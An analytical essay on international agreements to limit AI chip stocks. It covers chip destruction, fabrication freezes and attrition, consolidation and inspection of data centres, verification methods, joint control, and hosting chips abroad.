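Paying the owners would not compensate everyone who lost out. Paying Amazon would not help Anthropic, which rents its chips, unless the law also covered its rental contract. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 chips have been smuggled, and buying them at the same price would cost about $21 billion. Payment would reward people who broke the law, but without it they would have good reason to keep the chips hidden.

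One state could pay for destruction in another, as the United States did in Bulgaria. Paying for Chinese chips would be cheap for Washington, but compensating American companies would cost Beijing far more.

Owners would probably offer their oldest chips first. Shredding a million H100s would free enough electricity to run about 700,000 B200s, which together have more computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. If the agreement required destruction but allowed replacements, the state could end up with more computing power than before.

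The Soviet Union also kept its best missiles until last. In the first year of the INF Treaty, it destroyed 600 of its 718 SS-12s but only 192 of its 654 SS-20s. The treaty encouraged this order by setting an earlier deadline for shorter-range missiles such as the SS-12. But it also required that, at the end of the first phase, ballistic missiles make up no larger a share of either side's remaining intermediate-range missiles than they had in November 1987. An agreement on chips could similarly prevent the newest models from becoming a larger share of each side's remaining stock. This rule would matter most during the reductions, and also afterwards if some chips remained. Old chips would soon drop out of use anyway as they wore out and better ones outcompeted them.

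### Why MIRI's draft keeps the chips

MIRI's researchers considered requiring the destruction of all existing chips and decided against it. They accept that this would lengthen breakout time, because a violator would first have to learn to make chips, which is slow and hard to hide. But it would also deprive the world of useful AI services, and they think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them. Their draft therefore requires destruction only for chips that an owner wants to remove from the count.

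This reasoning works better for secret violations than for open ones, because North could expel the inspectors and keep all its chips. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that breakout times might then be too short, but they expect strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement to be enough. South might want more protection, because its rival has ten times as many chips.

Barnett and Scher of MIRI list the verifiable rollback of AI infrastructure and capabilities as an open question. They also ask how long breakout time needs to be, and how long a country such as China or North Korea would need to produce a chip as good as the H100 from different starting points. Without those answers, negotiators cannot say how many chips a state would have to destroy. Infrastructure is easier to roll back verifiably than capabilities, because inspectors can watch machines being shredded.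 No comparable procedure could show that a government had deleted every copy of a model, or erase its researchers' knowledge of how they built it.

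## Stopping production and letting the stock wear out

Governments could also shrink the stock of AI chips by agreeing to stop making new ones, a measure called a fabrication freeze. Owners would keep their existing chips and gradually lose them to failure and wear, a process called attrition. Nobody would have to destroy working chips or compensate their owners for them, but the stock would shrink slowly. At a commonly quoted loss rate of 9% a year, about half the chips would still work after seven years.

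MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats a full ban on chip production as a fallback if governments cannot monitor factories or prevent smuggling. The draft agreement lets production continue under monitoring and halts it only at plants that inspectors cannot track. It also lets its governing council limit annual output.

### The factories to watch

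A foundry prints processors on silicon wafers with lithography machines, while three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, stack layers of memory into high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory on a shared base. Koopmanschap and Barten count this step, called advanced packaging, among the bottlenecks because TSMC dominates it and no rival works at a comparable scale. MIRI's researchers think only two or three plants run the five-nanometre process that TSMC uses for most AI chips.

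Because a chip needs every one of these steps, governments could stop production by blocking any one of them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that other states can confirm a plant's complete shutdown with satellite images and electricity data. It also proposes controlling lithography machines and wafers, and watching for new plants under construction.

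A plant that stays open to make other products needs inspectors inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists cameras, employee interviews, inventory audits and records of every component transfer. It estimates that governments could set up factory inspections within a year and that tracking raw materials would take one to three years. These quick estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

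The inventory audits matter because a production line holds months of unfinished work. A state that had stockpiled printed processors and memory could package them after the freeze began and claim they were older chips.

China's factories would be harder to monitor than Taiwan's. Feith mentions dozens of Chinese plants that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei. Export controls have kept extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, so these plants rely on older lithography machines, which also make many ordinary chips. Monitoring ASML's newest machines would therefore reveal nothing about China's present output.

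Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because China claims the island and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. MIRI's researchers cite a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors to its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How fast the stock would shrink

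If chips fail at a constant rate, then

chips remaining = starting stock × (1 − annual loss)^years

At 9% a year, half remain after 7.3 years and a tenth after about 24.

The stock would be young when production stopped. If a stock has grown at a steady rate, its mean age is its doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.44 times as long. At the earlier doubling time of seven months, the mean age would be ten months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* now reports that new capacity doubles every nine months, which would make the mean age about 13 months.

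The number of chips in use would rise at first, because owners take time to install what they buy. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. If production had stopped then, the working stock would have grown by a quarter as owners installed the rest. With chips wearing out at 9% a year, the stock would have taken more than two years to fall back to 16 million.

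The constant rate is an assumption. If every chip instead failed after exactly six years, and the mean age at the start was 13 months, 94% of the chips would still work after three years and 60% after five, but none after six. Both sides would lose most of their computing power over a span of about two years, and a government that expected this might be tempted to break out while it still had the chips.

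### Failure rates and service lives

*How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) attributes the 9% figure to David Bader, a professor of data science. It matches a calculation from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Of these, Compute Law Blog counts 148 failures of the chips or the links between them and 72 of their memory. Together they equal 1.3% of the number of chips in 54 days, or 9% a year at that rate.

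But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has died. *Leto* (2026) explains that a memory error can stop a program but leave the chip able to run it again without a reset. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, operators resolved 22.7% of failures just by restarting on the same hardware.

In a newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 chips. Faults in the chips and their memory caused just under a third of these. With eight chips per server, that is a yearly fault rate of about 3% per chip. The researchers also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes. If chip faults caused the same share of those failures, the yearly rate would be 9%. Both rates count interruptions, so permanent losses should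 be lower.

Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides better evidence of permanent loss. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 chip-years and finds that reliability depended on how well the chips shed heat. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the survival curves for the best-cooled section as showing that more than 90% of the chips in its coolest positions survived six years, compared with just over 60% in its hottest. Those figures imply annual losses of less than 2% and about 8%, respectively. Titan's chips drew less power than today's, and its operators had to rework the hardware three times.

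Some estimates put chip lifetimes much lower. Shilov, in Tom's Hardware, reported a claim by an unnamed Google architect that heavily used chips last one to three years. Goedecke traced the quotation to an investor's social media post, probably taken from a paid interview, and contrasted it with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load. According to Fintool, Amazon's cloud division says it has retired A100s, Nvidia's model from 2020, only when they failed.

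*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failures of 2 to 5% a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. Without repairs, even the lower rate would remove more than a fifth of the stock each year.

| Loss rate | Roughly corresponds to | Half remain after | A tenth remain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Titan's coolest chips | 34 years | 114 years |
| 9% a year | Every chip fault in Meta's 2024 log counted as a loss | 7 years | 24 years |
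| 2% a month | IBM's lower figure, with no repairs | 3 years | 10 years |

For well-cooled chips with normal maintenance, 9% looks more like an upper estimate than a typical one. But nobody has yet observed how a large stock of modern AI chips ages. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s, so experience with older models may make newer chips seem more reliable than they are.

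#### Why owners would keep old chips

Companies usually retire chips long before they break. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a chip becomes economically worthless when its power and cooling cost more than its output earns.

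Under a freeze, owners would have no better chips to buy and fewer chips would work each year. The price of computing power would probably rise, giving owners good reason to run an old H100 until it failed. Large cloud companies use a six-year chip life in their accounts, which SiliconANGLE expects to shrink to five. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how long chips would last under a freeze.

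#### Repair, spare parts and lighter use

Most failures in Meta's newer log came from things other than the AI chips, such as storage drives, network cables and software. Owners could fix many of these with ordinary parts or with parts from dead servers. Failed memory, the largest single cause of interruptions, is harder to replace because it shares a package with the processor.

Repair would get harder as spare chips ran out. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that the wait for outside servicing already determined how long repairs took on one cluster of about 2,000 AI chips. Servicing often means swapping in a working unit, and a freeze would fix the supply of those units. Repairs also don't always last. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, and its team excluded them from large training runs. But the team also cut its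 daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults, so a new cluster's early failure rate overstates its later losses.

Owners can also slow the wear by running chips less. *EcoServe* (2025) estimates that an ordinary processor in a lightly loaded cloud server ages only 0.8 years over five years. AI chips run hotter, but switching one off should preserve it well. If 9% of running chips failed each year and stored chips never failed, a state that stored half its chips would have three-quarters of its stock left after 7.3 years, compared with half if it ran them all. The stored chips would also be in the best condition for a breakout. To prevent this, negotiators could require states to destroy a fixed share of their stored chips each year.

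### What attrition does to the margins

If two states' chips wear out at the same rate, the ratio between their stocks doesn't change. The table again uses the example of North, with 4 million chips, and South, with 400,000. A breakout takes 12 million chip-months, and detection and response take six months. Both states lose 9% of their chips a year.

| Years after the halt | North's chips | South's chips | North's breakout time | North's margin | South's margin |
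|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 million | 400,000 | 3 months | −3 months | 24 months |
| 7.3 | 2 million | 200,000 | 6 months | 0 months | 54 months |
| 14.7 | 1 million | 100,000 | 12 months | 6 months | 114 months |
| 24.4 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 30 months | 24 months | 294 months |

North still has ten times as many chips at the end, and the difference between the two margins, measured in months, has grown. But South is safer, because it eventually has time to stop a Northern breakout. South has to wait almost 15 years for the six-month margin that North could provide at once by destroying three-quarters of its chips. If 2% of the chips wore out each year, the wait would be nearly 70 years.

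Better algorithms could easily cancel the benefit. If they halved the computation needed for a breakout each year, North's breakout time would fall from three months to about 1.6 months after the first year, even with fewer working chips. Attrition therefore helps only if the agreement also slows research on algorithms.

The ratio would change if one side's chips wore out faster, but differences in age would probably have little effect. China's stock grew slightly more slowly than the world's in 2024 and 2025, and its growth rate implies that its chips are about 15 months old on average, compared with 13 for the world. If every chip lasted exactly six years, this difference would raise a 10-to-1 lead to only about 11 to 1 after five years.

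Differences in chip quality and repair could matter more. If North lost 9% of its chips a year and South lost 15%, because South had worse chips or fewer spare parts, North's lead would double to 20 to 1 in ten years. If South lost 5% a year, the lead would fall to 6.5 to 1. Smuggled Nvidia chips presumably come without the manufacturer's support, and there are no public data on how often Huawei's chips fail. China's stock may therefore wear out faster than America's, which would widen the gap.

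### Who gains from a freeze

In the short run, a freeze leaves the follower better off than no agreement would, because continued production would usually widen the gap. Suppose North makes 6 million chips a year and South makes 200,000. Without a freeze, after one year North would have 10 million chips and South 600,000. North's lead would have grown from 10 to 1 to nearly 17 to 1, and its breakout time would have fallen to just over a month.

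By stopping production, the follower gives up the chance to catch up through its own industry. How much it loses depends on how well that industry would have done. Feith, who favours tighter export controls, argues that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If so, China would give up little by stopping. In the same testimony, however, Feith describes chipmaking equipment as China's route to making advanced chips and depending less on the United States.

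Beijing's behaviour suggests it values this independence highly. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, but China had received none by April 2026. Feith thinks this may partly reflect resistance by Chinese officials, some of whom may want the country's AI laboratories to rely on Huawei. If China did turn away better chips to protect its own manufacturers, it would be reluctant to shut those manufacturers down.

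MIRI's draft would limit China's progress even while factories stayed open, because it restricts research on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The restriction applies to everyone, but the United States and its partners already have the better technology. A freeze would also preserve the American lead in existing chips.

### Evasion

The easiest way to weaken a freeze is to build as many chips as possible before it starts. Epoch AI reports that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a stock grew at that rate during a year of negotiations and then shrank by 9% a year, it would take almost ten years to return to its original size. Negotiators could discourage a rush by requiring states to destroy or surrender any chips made after the talks began.

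A state could also exaggerate its losses. If North's chips failed at 3% a year but it reported 9%, it could hide 240,000 working chips in the first year alone. MIRI's rule on broken chips would prevent this, but inspectors would have to certify the destruction of hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

Secret production is a more distant danger. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could secretly make advanced AI chips today, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide. Secret production becomes more plausible as algorithms improve and cruder chips become good enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests also tracking specialists, since only hundreds to thousands of people have the relevant skills in AI development, chip design or manufacturing.

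### Restarting the factories

If a factory can restart quickly, a freeze gives less protection as the years pass. Suppose North's idle factories could deliver 500,000 chips a month, starting six months after North left the agreement. Its breakout times would be as follows.

| Chips North has left | No new chips | Factories restart after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3 months | 3 months |
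| 1 million | 12 months | 9 months |
| 400,000 | 30 months | 11 months |

At first the factories would make no difference, since North would finish before they delivered any chips. After the stock had worn out for 24 years, restarting them would cut North's breakout time by nearly two-thirds. South would have 40,000 chips left and a thirtieth of North's factory capacity, so it would need about 41 months to break out. By then, idle factories would matter more than the surviving chips. The United States would need Taiwan's cooperation to restart many of them.

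The restart time depends on what happens to the plant. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and took more than four years to reach volume production, so a state that had to build a new plant might face a similar delay. A plant with its machines in place and its staff on the payroll could presumably resume within months. If the plant had been idle for a few years, its engineers would have found other jobs and its machines would need overhauling, but nobody seems to have measured how long recovery would take.

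Converting factories to other products would shorten the delay. The plants that make AI processors can also make smartphone chips, and MIRI's researchers think inspectors could easily tell the two apart because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits. A foundry could therefore stay in business under a freeze, but its machines would keep running and its engineers would stay in practice, so it would be ready to make AI chips again once it had the designs. Negotiators could get a longer delay at a lower economic cost by keeping the foundries open and dismantling the specialised packaging and memory lines, although the owners would still lose a very profitable business.

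### Civilian chips

Consumers might welcome a freeze at first. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* attributes shortages and higher prices of computer parts to AI data centres, and factories barred from making AI chips would have spare capacity to make chips for laptops and game consoles.

Those products could then be used to get around the freeze. Fortune (2025) notes that graphics processors in gaming consoles could do some AI work, and describes networks that link unused chips in homes and offices. Such networks are slower than a data centre, but a state could also buy gaming cards in bulk and install them together. If each card had a fifth of an H100's speed, 5 million of them would equal a million H100s in theory, though fewer in practice. Manufacturers would also design products that just met the rules, as Nvidia did when it made the H20 to comply with American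 export limits.

Hospitals, banks and other users would ask for replacements as their AI services deteriorated. MIRI's draft provides for this by allowing enough production to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Replacing 9% of the 2025 stock each year would take about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and would end the build-down. If the rule counted chips instead of computing power, owners could replace each failed H100 with a B300, which is about 2.5 times as fast. A stock of H100s would then gain about 13% in computing power in the first year, even though the number of chips stayed the same.

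## Moving chips into monitored or jointly run facilities

Consolidation means moving scattered chips into a small number of declared and monitored sites. Unlike destruction, it lets people keep using AI services. But the chips still exist, so the host state may be able to take them back.

### Three degrees of consolidation

The mildest agreement would leave chips with their owners at their current sites and have inspectors visit. A stricter agreement would also move chips from small sites into a few large ones. The strictest would put chips under joint or international control, so that no single state could decide how to use them.

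The earlier example, with 4 million chips in North and 400,000 in South, shows how each degree changes the margins. The table assumes that constant monitoring cuts detection time from two months to almost nothing, that having fewer sites to disable cuts response time from four months to two, and that a state would need three months to get chips working after seizing them from joint control.

| Arrangement | North's breakout time | North's margin | South's margin |
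|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered and unmonitored | 3 months | −3 months | 24 months |
| Inspected where they are | 3 months | −1 month | 26 months |
| Moved to fewer sites | 3 months | 1 month | 28 months |
| Under joint control | 6 months | 4 months | 31 months |

Inspection makes a secret breakout as visible as an open one, but North can still finish in three months. Only joint control lengthens the breakout time. South's margin is 27 months longer than North's in every row.

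Gathering 100,000 chips in one building would also make them much more useful to a government that seized them. The same chips would be awkward to use for a single training run if they were scattered across a thousand clusters of 100.

### MIRI's 16-chip rule

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's requires consolidation. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared site. MIRI's researchers think this is the only workable option short of destroying the chips, because today's chips are not secure enough to monitor remotely.

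They chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would take to break the rules on training. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the size at which a training run requires approval, and about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which training is banned. Somebody with an undeclared cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but evading the ban would be slow.

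Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, under private ownership, once they had cameras, tamper-evident seals and better physical security. Chips would have to move out of any site that could not be made secure. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any site within 12 hours. States would have to merge sites if there were too many to monitor.

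Most AI chips are already in large data centres, so the plan would mostly involve sending inspectors there rather than moving chips. It would shorten detection time but leave the breakout time of a state like North almost unchanged.

#### Phases and methods

The timetable in an appendix to the draft starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and can be misused the fastest.

| Deadline | Clusters covered | Main ways to find them | Time for the smallest of these to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
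|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100-equivalents | Owners' reports, satellite images, inspections | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | Sales records, interviews with builders and technicians, visits to sites with unusual power use | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | Records of start-ups and research organisations, payments to owners, black-market monitoring | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | Payments to owners, undercover operations, informers | 2 years |

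Each deadline roughly matches the time that the smallest cluster in its group would need to complete a banned run. Larger clusters in the group would be faster, and one with 9,000 chips could finish in about 31 hours, more than a week before the Day 10 deadline.

Starting on Day 1 would also take a lot of preparation. Governments would have to locate the big clusters, train inspectors and prepare buildings for the relocated chips beforehand. On the first day, staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips. Finding the large sites might take days or weeks, but moving chips could take longer if the receiving sites needed more space and power.

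The timetable doesn't quite fit the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit. Two years looks more realistic for the smallest clusters. A phased start would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give states more time to hide chips.

#### Why small clusters are harder

Satellite images and electricity records are little help in finding small data centres, which look like ordinary buildings. Sales records are also less reliable for small sites, and each site has fewer workers who might report it. The authorities would depend on owners coming forward, or on police work against smugglers. A foreign government could not easily do that police work itself, so it would have to trust its rival to do it.

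The limit may also have to fall over time. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection as today. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

### Checking what the chips do

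Inspectors need to distinguish permitted work, such as running existing models for customers, from forbidden training and research, but counting the chips at a site does not show which is happening. Visits and cameras are available now, while most technical methods of verification are still in development.

#### Inspectors and cameras

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that physical inspections could begin immediately. The nuclear industry has long used them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals on equipment and material, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

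Inspectors can confirm which machines are in a building and how they are connected, but they can't tell what program is running by watching the chips on camera. A hidden cable or transmitter could bypass the other methods, so those methods still depend on physical inspection.

#### Power readings

Training an AI model draws electricity in a different pattern from running one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of the permitted work, idling and running a model, and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in one of five ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training that alternated with ordinary work,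 with a median delay of three seconds.

The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a serious violation would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once.

A more serious weakness is that the operator could tamper with the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold. The program then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms that might have revealed the tampering. Inspectors would therefore have to control what ran on the chips during recording.

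Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. Two other teams in 2026 instead trained classifiers on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. According to Kimpson, the classifiers reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% against some disguises that were not in the training examples.

#### Network measurements

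*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable that enters or leaves a site. For each piece of data, the device would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors would keep the fingerprints while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspectors could pick fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

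This is only a design so far, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a site, but would not directly prevent the work. If the host later expelled the inspectors, it could collect a secretly trained model from inside the building. Measuring traffic between the chips and slowing the fast connections that training needs would both help.

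#### On-chip reporting

Chips could also record their own work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware methods and finds that those most needed for a treaty are still in research and development. These include meters that count a chip's operations, proof that a developer trained a model as declared, and hardware off-switches. MIRI's researchers expect reliable on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop. States would then have to retrofit old chips or wait for new ones.

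Some leading chips already have "confidential computing", which lets a chip prove which program it is running without exposing the data. It could be useful quite soon, but it might not withstand a determined government. Distrust is another obstacle to new on-chip controls. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China might therefore suspect that an American chip with a built-in meter also contained a spying device. They prefer equipment outside the chip, which could use simpler components that both sides can inspect.

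#### Re-running declared work

An operator could declare every job its chips had run, and inspectors could repeat a sample on other machines to see whether the results matched. They would then add up the chip time the verified jobs had used and check whether the remaining time was enough for a violation.

A site with 100,000 H100s has 3 million chip-days in a month, and a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 of them. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99.6% of the chip time to rule out a single banned run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to detect, since it would occupy the whole site for almost four months.

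Re-running AI computations also requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, and none exists. Exact repetition is difficult too, because the same computation can give different results.

Even a complete record of training would not show what existing models were doing. MIRI's researchers consider it much harder to show that a model is not doing forbidden research than to show that nobody is training a new one. They were somewhat reassured that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing such research very far. That is less reassuring now that AI systems do some of the laboratories' research.

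#### Trade and military secrets

MIRI's draft would require developers to show human inspectors all the code and data for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run. The inspectors could not take any data away, but they could still remember any clever training methods they saw.

Monitoring instruments can also reveal secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can expose the data a chip is processing, even with confidential computing. Kimpson took readings far more often, almost 200,000 times a second. Averaging readings over longer periods is safer but might make hidden training harder to detect. A compromise would be to analyse the detailed readings inside a sealed system that reports only whether it found a violation.

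Precisely timed measurements of sounds or electrical pulses could also reveal where a military site is. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Other states might consider this unfair, and a government planning to cheat would have good reason to put its secret project at one of these sites.

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. If an agreement came sooner, inspectors would have to accept more doubt or keep many chips switched off.

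### Joint control

Two rival states could also run a data centre together. Harack and colleagues describe one where nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree, and where each side may keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if somebody attacks the site. Its main purpose would be to check declared work from other data centres, but a larger one could also train and run AI models. The site would hold both sides' secrets, and the researchers know of no public way to secure it against the most capable hackers.

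States could share control of chips without housing them together if every chip needed a digital licence to run. A state that issued its own licences could leave the agreement and keep running its chips, even if others could monitor the licensing. If its rival issued them, a state that left would lose the use of its chips until it found a way to bypass the licence requirement. But the rival could also threaten to withhold licences in an unrelated dispute. Several parties could issue licences jointly, although each would have a veto if the rules required unanimity.

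Plan A has a similar aim. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, its chips would eventually have software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time, and would have cruder off-switches until that software was ready. This would guard against misuse as long as the switches worked, and it would let each government shut down part of the other's economy.

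#### An international organisation

The most ambitious proposals would give an international organisation most of the world's frontier computing power. One is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority in the 1950s. The new body would gather chips at a few sites, develop AI there under common safety rules and give member states access for approved uses. It could refuse access to a state that broke the rules.

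Critics object that whoever controlled this organisation would control the most powerful AI in the world, with no rival to restrain them. Supporters propose letting a minority of members, perhaps 30%, switch the chips off. That could stop a captured organisation from using its computing power, but it would not make the organisation serve everyone fairly. A minority could also threaten to switch the chips off to extract concessions from the rest.

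Supporters also argue that a race would concentrate power even more. MIRI's researchers make the same argument for their own plan, which would leave most chips in private hands. They think that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That risk is a reason to prefer some agreement to none, but it does not show that one organisation should hold most of the chips.

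Plan A is meant to avoid such a monopoly by making companies publish their research and by giving other countries a share of computing power. Its planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leading laboratory. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* expresses less confidence, because a government could adopt the restrictions without the measures that spread power.

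An international organisation would not necessarily remove the imbalance between the United States and China. If it began by using existing data centres, about three-quarters of its computing power would be in the United States.

### If the host expels the inspectors

Harack and colleagues advise planners to assume that a host state can seize any site on its territory by force, even one under foreign or joint guard. If domestic companies still own the chips, the government would hardly need force. It could order the inspectors out, disconnect the cameras and start using the chips the same day. In the example, North would reach the forbidden capability in three months, a month before South was ready to respond.

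States have left arms agreements to build the weapons they banned, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. North Korea had to build the bomb first, whereas a state that took over a data centre would already have working machines.

MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before it withdraws. During that year, the other parties could act to ensure that the withdrawing state did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and that state would have to cooperate. A state that left in order to break out would have little reason to wait or cooperate. The others would at least know where its declared chips were, so they could disable them more quickly, but they would have to be willing to attack or sabotage another country's data centres.

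Locks on the chips might provide some delay. If North had placed three-quarters of its chips under joint control and needed a month to break the locks, its breakout time would rise from 3 months to 3.75, still less than the 4 months South needs to respond. To give South six months to spare, the locks would have to hold for more than nine months while North's engineers were free to take the chips apart. Harack and colleagues think that simple locks on racks might be easy to get around, while controls built into the chips might be extremely difficult to defeat. Hardware off-switches are still in development, so nobody can promise a nine-month delay today.

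Locks would narrow the gap between North's and South's breakout times only if North accepted them on a larger share of its chips than South did. If North locked three-quarters of its chips and South locked none, locks that held for just over nine months would cut the gap from 27 months to 20. If both locked the same share, both breakout times would lengthen and the gap would stay at 27 months. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could instead move a growing share of their chips to neutral territory, where a state that broke the agreement would risk losing them.

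## Hosting chips in third countries

A government can seize chips on its own soil within hours, but it would have to invade another country to seize chips there. This makes a third country an attractive place to host some of the stronger side's chips. However, moving them does not by itself slow a breakout, because their owner can still use them over the internet.

### Ownership, custody, remote use and the off-switch

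Four kinds of control over a chip can belong to four different parties. The legal owner collects the income and can sell the chip. The host state has physical custody, including control of the building, the electricity and the data cables. Remote users send work to the chip. The power to switch it off may belong to the host, to the company that runs the data centre or, if the chip has a built-in lock, to somebody on another continent.

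Legal ownership matters least in a breakout, because a chip's owner can change without changing where the chip is or who uses it. G42 is an AI company controlled by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Emirati officials have reportedly promised that it will become an American company with mostly American investors, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). G42's chips would then be American-owned but still in Abu Dhabi.

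Remote use of the hosted chips matters most. Suppose North moves 3 million of its 4 million chips to a third state, East, and then breaks out. As before, a breakout takes 12 million chip-months, detection takes two months and response takes four.

| What happens to North's use of the chips in East | North's breakout time | North's margin |
|---|---|---|
| It continues throughout | 3 months | −3 months |
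| East ends it after two months | 6 months | 0 months |
| East ends it at once | 12 months | 8 months |

In the second case, North's 4 million chips do two-thirds of the work before East cuts them off, and the million chips at home need four more months to finish. In the third case, detection takes no time, so only the four months of response count against the margin. Custody helps only if the host is willing and able to end remote use quickly.

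Chinese companies already use chips hosted in third countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites a forecast that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That could power B200s equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, or two-thirds of the total that Epoch AI attributed to all Chinese owners at the end of 2025. In a Chinese breakout, those chips would count towards China's computing power until Malaysia or the chips' owners cut off ByteDance's access.

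### The US AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export rules that divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import as many AI chips as they liked. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could import none. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, could import 49,901 H100-equivalents each through 2027.

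The middle tier's cap had exceptions. Small orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents did not count towards it. A company that met strict security standards and cut its supply-chain ties with China could have about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027.

American cloud companies could build in the middle tier if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the top tier as a whole, and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. CSIS counts 19 further requirements, including staff vetting, secure transport and reports of installed chips. Companies also had to check their customers' identities, tell the US government when anyone trained an advanced model, and limit how fast data could leave a site so that thieves could not quickly copy a model.

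Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers three aims from the Framework's rules: keep the largest training runs in the United States and trusted countries, make other countries depend on American technology before China could offer an alternative, and deny China advanced chips and models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts.

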